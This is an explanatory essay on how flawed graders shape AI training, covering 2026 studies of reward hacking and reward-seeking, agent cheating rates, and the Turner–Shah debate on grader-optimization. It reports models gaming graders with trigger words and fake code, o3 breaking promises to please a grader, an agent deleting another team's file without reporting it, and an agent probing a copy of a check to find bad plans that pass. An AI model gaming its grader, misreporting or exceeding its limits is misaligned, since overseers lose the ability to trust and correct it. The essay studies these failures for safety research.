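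Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They also found that random grading errors slow training without much effect on the final result. They then tested errors that depend on the answer, starting with a grader that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy stopped improving because it can't learn from the grades once every answer gets full marks. Another grader accepted any answer containing "python". The model began writing fake Python code with invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

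The two studies are compatible, because Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so no way of answering made an error more likely. A grader that accepts a random 1 percent of wrong answers will still accept 1 percent of them after training. But if it accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, and 1 percent of wrong answers contain it at first, training can raise that share to 100 percent. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't cover such persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a small AI judge, the model's accuracy peaked early and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising.

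Wrongly rejecting good answers is less dangerous than wrongly accepting bad ones, because the model can learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejection. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on arithmetic with a grader that rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to fool the language detector with repeated words. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

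A grader's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome of training. A grader that accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one caused training to plateau. A grader that accepted wrong answers in only one of those directions made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model toward answers that were consistently too high or consistently too low.

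When Egashira and colleagues used various short phrases as triggers, two other properties did help predict the outcome: how often the model produced the phrase before training, and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases that went with bad answers caused collapse, while phrases that went with good answers tended to cause plateaus. Rare phrases that went with bad answers mostly disappeared.

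### Errors that help and errors that only slow learning

Some errors improve training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified model in which training pushes each answer up or down at a rate equal to

probability of the answer × (its reward − the current average reward).

Suppose a model has three possible answers. The table compares training on the true reward with training on a grader that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at zero.

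| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push with true reward | Push with mediocre answer scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 89% | 0 | −0.053 | −0.009 |
| Mediocre | 10% | 0.5 | +0.044 | −0.001 |
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.009 | +0.010 |

With the true reward, the mediocre answer gains almost five times as fast as the best one because the model gives it more often. As the mediocre answer takes over, the average reward approaches 0.5 and progress slows. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. Training with the grader that scores the mediocre answer at zero avoids this stall.

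The same mechanism can do harm without any reward hacking. Suppose the answer in the middle row is worthless but the grader scores it 0.5. The grader still gives the best answer the highest score and never ranks a worse answer above a better one, so it meets the ordering condition with zero tolerance, has zero selection error, and would be safe for picking the best answer. But training will first move toward the overrated answer and may stay there for a long time. A surrogate that is good enough for choosing among finished candidates can therefore be a poor training signal.

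Other errors make little difference. Underrating an answer that deserves a below-average score usually does no harm, because training was already pushing it down. Errors on answers the model almost never gives also matter little at first, which fits the finding that rare bad phrases died out. But longer training weakens this protection. In Shang and colleagues' theorem, the probability below which an answer is negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

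The analysis assumes a single question and exact calculations of each update, but the researchers also tested its implications on real language models. Measures of grader quality that account for the harm from each ranking error usually predicted training results better than plain ranking accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. The researchers also found that giving partial credit can backfire when a model is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

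### Models that aim for a high score

Training updates push a model toward high scores, but a capable model may also form beliefs about its grader and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It's hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that aims to do what they want.

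Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. The researchers used training because a model might recognize a prompt containing these claims as a test. They then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

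| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The models' tendency to follow the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers also rose across 14 coding tests, though not in every one. These versions of o3 came from a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI released. Training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

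Cheating rates vary widely among released models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

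iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs. Grok 4.7 reached 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. The same flawed check could therefore be adequate for one model and nearly useless for another. Even the lowest rate adds up, since an agent that cheats at 0.8 percent of independent opportunities has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100. Gray Swan's own target, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is "very close to 0%".

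A model's cheating rate also depends on whether it has seen other agents get away with cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated without having seen anyone else's work. The rate was 94 percent among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. A low cheating rate among agents working alone may therefore be a poor predictor of how they behave in teams.

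Checks used to measure cheating can also miss some of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to review agents' actions and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This method doesn't rely on a judge, but it detects only the use of planted loopholes.

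### Which properties of a grader predicted harm

The average size of a grader's errors was a poor predictor of how much damage it did. In Arunkumar and colleagues' audit of test explanations, the recall grader was off by 0.09 on average and the 15 percent noise grader by 0.16, but they did similar damage. The grader that checks only the decision was off by 0.63 and did less damage than the sufficiency grader, which was off by 0.24. The grader's score was also a poor predictor, since it was highest in some of the worst runs.

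Ranking errors predicted harm better, especially among answers that the model already gives or can easily learn to give. Harm also depended on whether the behavior that triggers an error interferes with the task, and whether the grader still gives different scores to different answers. Most of these properties depend on the model as well as the grader, and they change as training changes the model's answers. An audit before training can therefore rule out some bad graders but can't license a grader for the whole run.

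Developers who can obtain some true measurements can use them during training. Egashira and colleagues found that using the correct grader in one step out of ten mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it in one step out of two. In most of these runs the model kept producing the trigger, so the flawed grader came to accept everything and provided no training signal. The model learned the arithmetic from the steps with the correct grader.

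## Must an evaluator withstand every plan that could be put to it?

A planning agent compares plans before it acts on one. Its evaluator is a surrogate, and its pool of candidates is every plan it can think of. By the ordering theorem, choosing the top-scoring plan is safe for every possible pool only if the evaluator never scores a much worse plan as high as a better one. Researchers in agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose, disagree about whether a safe AI system needs an evaluator that good.

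### Why a strong search seems to demand a perfect evaluator

Suppose an agent chooses among 10 actions at each of 30 steps, which gives 10³⁰ possible plans. If its evaluator badly overrates one plan in 10¹⁸, it overrates a trillion plans. An agent that compares every plan and takes the highest-scoring one, a procedure called *argmax*, will choose one of that trillion if any of them outscores the plan that is actually best. Correcting the scores may not help, because the search will also find flaws in the correction, as Yudkowsky argued.

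Demski and Garrabrant treat this as part of a larger problem, *robust delegation*, in which an agent wants to create a more capable successor that will pursue the first agent's goals. People who build an advanced AI system face this problem, and so does an AI system that rewrites its own code. The designer chooses the successor's goal, but the successor will think of plans the designer never considered. A mistake in the goal that made no difference to the designer's own plans can therefore determine what the successor does.

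Part of the problem has a known remedy. Suppose a designer builds a box that observes the world and outputs a reward, and an agent plans to maximize that reward. A capable agent may realize that it can get more by altering the box. Demski, drawing on work by Daniel Dewey, describes an agent that instead uses the present box to evaluate possible futures. Altering the box then gains nothing, because the present box doesn't score a future higher just because an altered box would output more reward there. But if the present box overrates some future, the agent will still aim for that future.

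### Turner's case against grader-optimization

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner accepts that a strong search will exploit an imperfect evaluator, but he concludes that people shouldn't build agents that need a perfect one. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural." In 2022 he was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train an evaluator able to withstand an equally intelligent agent, and about 90 percent confident that nobody would do so even if the evaluator were somewhat smarter than the agent.

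Turner criticizes a design in which an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* scores them. He defines *grader-optimization* as the case where the grader's output is the main or only quantity that the actor optimizes. Someone whose only goal in life is to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun is a grader-optimizer. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not, because he uses the ratings to choose without making a high rating his main goal.

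The definition concerns what motivates a finished agent, not how developers trained it. A developer can reward an agent for touching a diamond without producing an agent that wants high grades. The grader doesn't have to physically exist. An agent that looks for the plan Albert Einstein would have rated highest is a grader-optimizer, even though it can't tamper with Einstein.

Turner illustrates the difference with two versions of a boy whose mother wants him to work hard and behave well at school. *Evaluation-child* wants to carry out plans that his mother would rate as hardworking and well-behaved, whereas *value-child* wants to work hard and behave well.

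At first evaluation-child and value-child act alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that plans involving the teacher get slightly higher ratings, so he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. When he is much smarter, he studies his model of her judgment and finds that if he scribbles certain symbols on an unused blackboard and tilts his head a certain way, the model returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The plan involves no schoolwork, but he has no reason to reject it, because a high rating is all he wants. Value-child has no reason to draw the symbols, because he wants to work hard and drawing them isn't hard work.

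Turner also appeals to the *non-adversarial principle*, from Yudkowsky's own writing on Arbital. The principle is that designers should not build a computation that is trying to hurt them, even if they expect to defeat it. A grader-optimizer violates this principle because the actor looks for ways to fool the grader while the designers try to make the grader harder to fool. Even if the designers succeed, they have spent resources on both the attack and the defense.

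In a few cases a grader can withstand every plan. A grader that gives a score of 1 to one fully described action and 0 to everything else leaves nothing to exploit. Similarly, a sound proof checker never accepts a false proof. Turner's claim, though, is about real-world plans that the designers could not have specified themselves.

Several people proposed repairs for graders of that kind. One suggested using many graders with different training, so that a bad plan would pass only if all of them misjudged it. The researcher Wei Dai said that if he were a grader with 5,000 years to judge a plan, he would spend the first 4,999 improving his own judgment, then refuse to look at any plan he still couldn't judge safely. Turner replied to both that the actor would keep looking for whatever the new procedure missed.

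### How an agent could avoid fooling itself

An agent that values diamonds also has to estimate how many diamonds a plan will produce, and its estimates will contain errors. Turner argues that an agent that can reason about its own thinking has no reason to seek out those errors. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate Turner's reasoning. Suppose the agent is deciding how to spend its next hour of planning.

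1. It could look for improvements to its method of making diamonds. It expects this to produce 1,000 extra diamonds.
2. It could search every conceivable plan for the one with the highest estimate. It predicts that the winning estimate would be about a billion.
3. It knows that an estimate so high would almost certainly be a mistake. For example, the winning plan might be to simulate a deceptive superintelligence that convinces the agent that the plan makes diamonds. The agent expects such a plan to produce almost none.
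4. It wants diamonds, so it works on its method.

A grader-optimizer would choose the search in step 2, because an estimate of a billion is exactly what it wants.

Vivek Hebbar, who commented on Turner's essays, gave a shorter version of the argument. An evaluator that is any good at judging its own weaknesses will give a low score to the plan "search widely and do whatever this evaluator scores highest."

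Hebbar's version assumes the evaluator is trying to approximate some ideal goal. Turner doesn't think people have such a goal. In his view, a person's values are a large collection of learned influences on decisions, which he calls *shards*. Someone who values candy may have thousands of small habits that lead toward candy. If one disappears, such as salivating at the word "candy," the person still values candy. Turner concludes that values don't have to be right in every situation, because they steer the search and are not what it maximizes.

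For the same reason, Turner objects to how theorists have posed the problem. Arbital describes the task of designing a diamond maximizer that can't reflect on itself. The restriction was meant to make the task easier, but Turner thinks it may have ruled out the solution.

Turner doesn't claim that a reflective agent is immune to mistakes. Value-child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him work harder. He would be disastrously overestimating the plan, but he would have come across it by accident. Turner expects accidental errors to be much rarer and smaller than the ones an agent finds by looking for them.

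### Slightly wrong values

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied that the selection pressure remains even if the grader is gone. Any highly capable agent selects its plans strongly for something. If training has given it slightly wrong values, it will find plans that are excellent by those values and possibly terrible by ours. Shah's example is an "almost-value-child" who values challenging things that take hard work, so he enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a developer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for making them. The agent could then learn to want pictures, and it would make few diamonds even though it had no grader to fool.

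Steve Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that the programmer and the agent may understand "diamond" differently. If the agent mass-produces something that only it counts as a diamond, it will believe it has found a clever manufacturing method, but from the programmer's perspective it has exploited an edge case. Byrnes argued that this is the same conflict as that between actor and grader, and that it seems to vanish only because Turner's description leaves out the programmer. He also thought Turner's real objection was to simple graders that never change. After the two talked, Turner attributed much of their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and added the definition of grader-optimization given above.

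Turner's answer to Shah is that imperfect values and imperfect graders fail differently. He expects superintelligent versions of two people, one obsessed with pink diamonds and the other with white, to both make diamonds. But an agent that wants high evaluations of its diamond plans would make none. A single badly overrated plan is also enough to make such a grader-optimizer go wrong, because it is looking for that plan. Turner grants that an agent with bad values would still be deadly.

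Turner's examples show that some errors in values are harmless, but the agent that learned to want pictures has a different kind of error. Its strongest value is for the wrong thing, and more intelligence would make it better at producing pictures. His argument therefore depends on which kind of error training usually produces, and thought experiments can't determine that.

### Does good planning require a wide search?

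Dai expects an AI system that doesn't maximize to lose a fair fight, such as economic competition from equal starting points, against another developer's system that does. Turner thinks this is backwards, because a system that considers every plan has to use computing power to defend its evaluator against the worst of them, while a reflective system never generates most of those plans. He says that he considers at most about three plans in most planning sessions, and that most of the work is coming up with them.

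Commenters compared the two kinds of planning to two ways of getting an essay from a language model. Suppose the model has ten equally plausible choices for each word of a 600-word essay, so any particular sensible essay has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that the model starts repeating the word "good," and a 99 percent chance at each word that it continues. An essay consisting only of "good" then has a probability of about one in 400 million. It is by far the most probable single essay, so a search for the most probable essay will find it. Random sampling from the model will almost never produce it, because there are so many sensible essays. In the same way, a planner that samples a few plans from a good model of sensible plans may never draw the bizarre ones that argmax would select.

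This protection weakens as the task gets harder. If only one sensible plan in a billion would work, the planner has to draw about a billion plans or steer toward the good ones, and either puts pressure on its evaluator again. Quantilizers have the same limitation. Shah added that considering only two or three plans doesn't in itself make the planner safe, since some process selected those plans too.

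Shah also questioned Turner's sketch of a diamond-making planner. The program starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, and adopts one that raises the predicted number of diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. Shah thought this looked like a grader-optimizer because the loop keeps pushing the prediction up. Turner disagreed but acknowledged that the sketch leaves a lot out. As written, though, the loop would accept a change that raises the prediction without producing more diamonds. Safety therefore depends on the part that suggests changes, and the sketch doesn't show how an agent would learn not to suggest changes like that.

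A later comment distinguishes being guided by an evaluation from aiming for a high one. It is almost a truism that people do what they feel motivated to do, so in a sense an internal grader guides every choice. A hedonist also plans how to produce that feeling. Turner replied that he didn't disagree with any of this. An evaluation guides the sketch, as it guides people, but nothing in the sketch represents a high evaluation as the goal.

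To test how much a narrow planner gives up, researchers could give several planners the same imperfect evaluator on tasks with known true values, and let one consider three plans, another a thousand and another a million. Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison for text, and the heaviest search did worse than a moderate one. That supports Turner, but only where the maximizer's evaluator is a poor guide to what it needs to win. A competitor that maximizes something easy to measure, such as its bank balance, may not have this problem.

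### Can an agent recognize a plan that would mislead it?

In the diamond example, the agent avoided a trap because it could predict that the highest estimate would be a mistake. Dai doubts that agents can do this reliably, because people regularly fall for scams and join cults even though they don't set out to fool themselves and consider only a limited range of ideas. Turner replied that in most of these cases other people had shaped the ideas to win converts. Dai answered that many destructive ideologies come from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions. In response, Turner raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, though he didn't think this affected his case against grader-optimizers. Dai also pointed out that an AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as one does, and so might run into as many dangerous ideas.

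The answer matters more for a wide search than for a narrow one. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would mislead the agent, and the agent recognizes 99 percent of these. If it considers three plans, the chance that a misleading one gets through is about three in a million. If it considers a million plans, about 100 are misleading and on average one gets through, which may well have the highest estimate. An agent with modest self-knowledge can therefore be safe if it plans narrowly, but a very wide search requires almost perfect self-knowledge.

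The agent may be unable to recognize some errors. Shah imagines a diamond-making AI system that thinks of a way to save energy by allowing some impurities. With a huge fleet of factories, even a 0.001 percent saving is worth having, so the system studies whether the impure stones still count as diamonds. Its search for efficiency keeps leading it to borderline cases like this, even though it isn't trying to fool itself. Its designers might classify those cases differently, and it can't discover this by examining its own concept of a diamond.

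Researchers could test an agent's self-knowledge by planting flaws in its evaluator, letting the agent decide how to search, and seeing whether it avoids the flaws without being told to. Some of the flaws would need to be of a kind the agent hadn't met in training. If it avoided only familiar kinds, that would support Turner's account for ordinary planning but give little reassurance about an agent meant to find plans nobody has thought of.

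### Can training instill values without a reliable grader?

In the parable, Turner stipulates that value-child's mother can make him care about hard work. A developer has to instill values in an agent by choosing which behavior to reward, and Shah argues that this still requires a grader. If developers can't accurately evaluate the agent's plans, they will sometimes reward it for the wrong reasons, and it will learn the wrong values. If they can, they already have the robust grader that Turner hoped to do without.

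Shah himself calls this argument loose and points out a gap in it. Instilling values might take only an 80 percent solution to the evaluation problem, while a grader-optimizer might need one that is more than 99 percent complete. Turner's case rests largely on that difference. A grader that serves as the agent's goal has to be right about everything the agent could imagine, whereas one used in training only has to be right about the situations that actually come up, and perhaps only until the agent is smart enough to protect its own values.

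Two commenters disagreed about whether training would leave an agent with a habit of looking for errors in its evaluator. Suppose that about every 100 training steps the agent discovers a trick that the evaluator overrates, and the developers take 50 steps to correct the evaluator. One commenter argued that the correction never punishes the habit, which was rewarded for those 50 steps and may survive until the agent is in use, when it will meet new errors to exploit. The other replied that ordinary diamond-making habits earn rewards the whole time, so the habit of looking for errors would steadily lose influence. The outcome probably depends on details such as which parts of the agent each correction changes.

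Some of the 2026 training experiments bear on this question. Some of the flawed graders that Egashira and colleagues used left the intended skill mostly intact, while others destroyed it. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 increasingly sided with the grader, which weakens the hope that rewarding a task will by itself produce an agent that cares about the task. This finding doesn't establish grader-optimization in Turner's sense, because a model can side with the grader in a conflict without a high grade being its main goal.

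A more direct test would be to train agents with graders of varying accuracy, then put them in situations where the intended goal and the rewarded one diverge and the agents believe nobody is grading. Shah's argument would be much weaker if moderately accurate graders usually produced agents that pursued the intended goal. But if small grading errors usually turned into lasting wrong values, Turner's alternative would need a grader nearly as good as the one he considers unattainable.

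### A grader as a goal and a grader as a check

An evaluator can be useful for inspecting an agent that pursues some other goal, even if it would be a terrible target for an agent to optimize. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) discusses this for AI helpers that oversee a main AI system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if the helper provides its training signal or if the main system understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely when the main system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output, for example when the helper is a tool that inspects the system's internal workings for signs of a hidden goal. The risk also depends on the main system's ability and computing power.

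Suppose a check wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000. A well-meaning agent submits plans for making diamonds, and 1 percent of them are bad by mistake. The check will approve a bad plan about once in 100,000 submissions. Now suppose another agent wants only approval and has a copy of the check. The check's error rate is the same, but this agent searches for the errors before submitting anything. After trying 10,000 bad plans on the copy, it will have found about ten that pass, and it can submit one of those first.

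Dai's example of grant funding shows the same contrast among people. Some applicants will say whatever gets them money, and charitable funders respond by trying to make their reviews harder to fool. Nobody concludes that reviewing grants is hopeless. Turner agreed that funders should do this, given that such applicants exist, but he thought that someone designing a charitable system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with applicants who care only about the funders' ratings. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, Shah similarly compares using AI systems for alignment research to hiring people. An employer may hire someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it. Shah considers this risk more severe with AI, but sees it as something to reduce, not a reason to stop hiring.

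A check loses this advantage if the agent has bad goals. An agent that wants to make pictures of diamonds doesn't care about approval for its own sake, but if it needs approval to build its factory, it has a reason to look for plans that the check overrates. If it can revise a plan after each refusal, it also learns where the check fails, as the attackers did with public leaderboards. Developers can cause the same problem without any intent on the agent's part if they discard every agent that fails a check and train new ones until one passes. This selects for agents that the check overrates.

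A check could look at an agent's reasons instead of its plans. In an exchange with Shah, one commenter suggested a tool that detects whether an agent chose a plan because it expects diamonds or because it found an error in its grader, so nobody would need to predict what a complicated plan will do. The commenter argued that developers should use such a tool during training to give the agent the right values. If they used it only to restrain a grader-optimizer, they would be relying entirely on a restraint that the agent had no wish to preserve.

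Shah replied that people often don't know what they want an agent to value. They may want it to follow a process, such as helping them work out what they want. For tasks like that, he would choose a grader-optimizer if the only alternative were an agent with values of its own. The commenter still thought the alternative was more promising, but agreed that this wasn't obvious.
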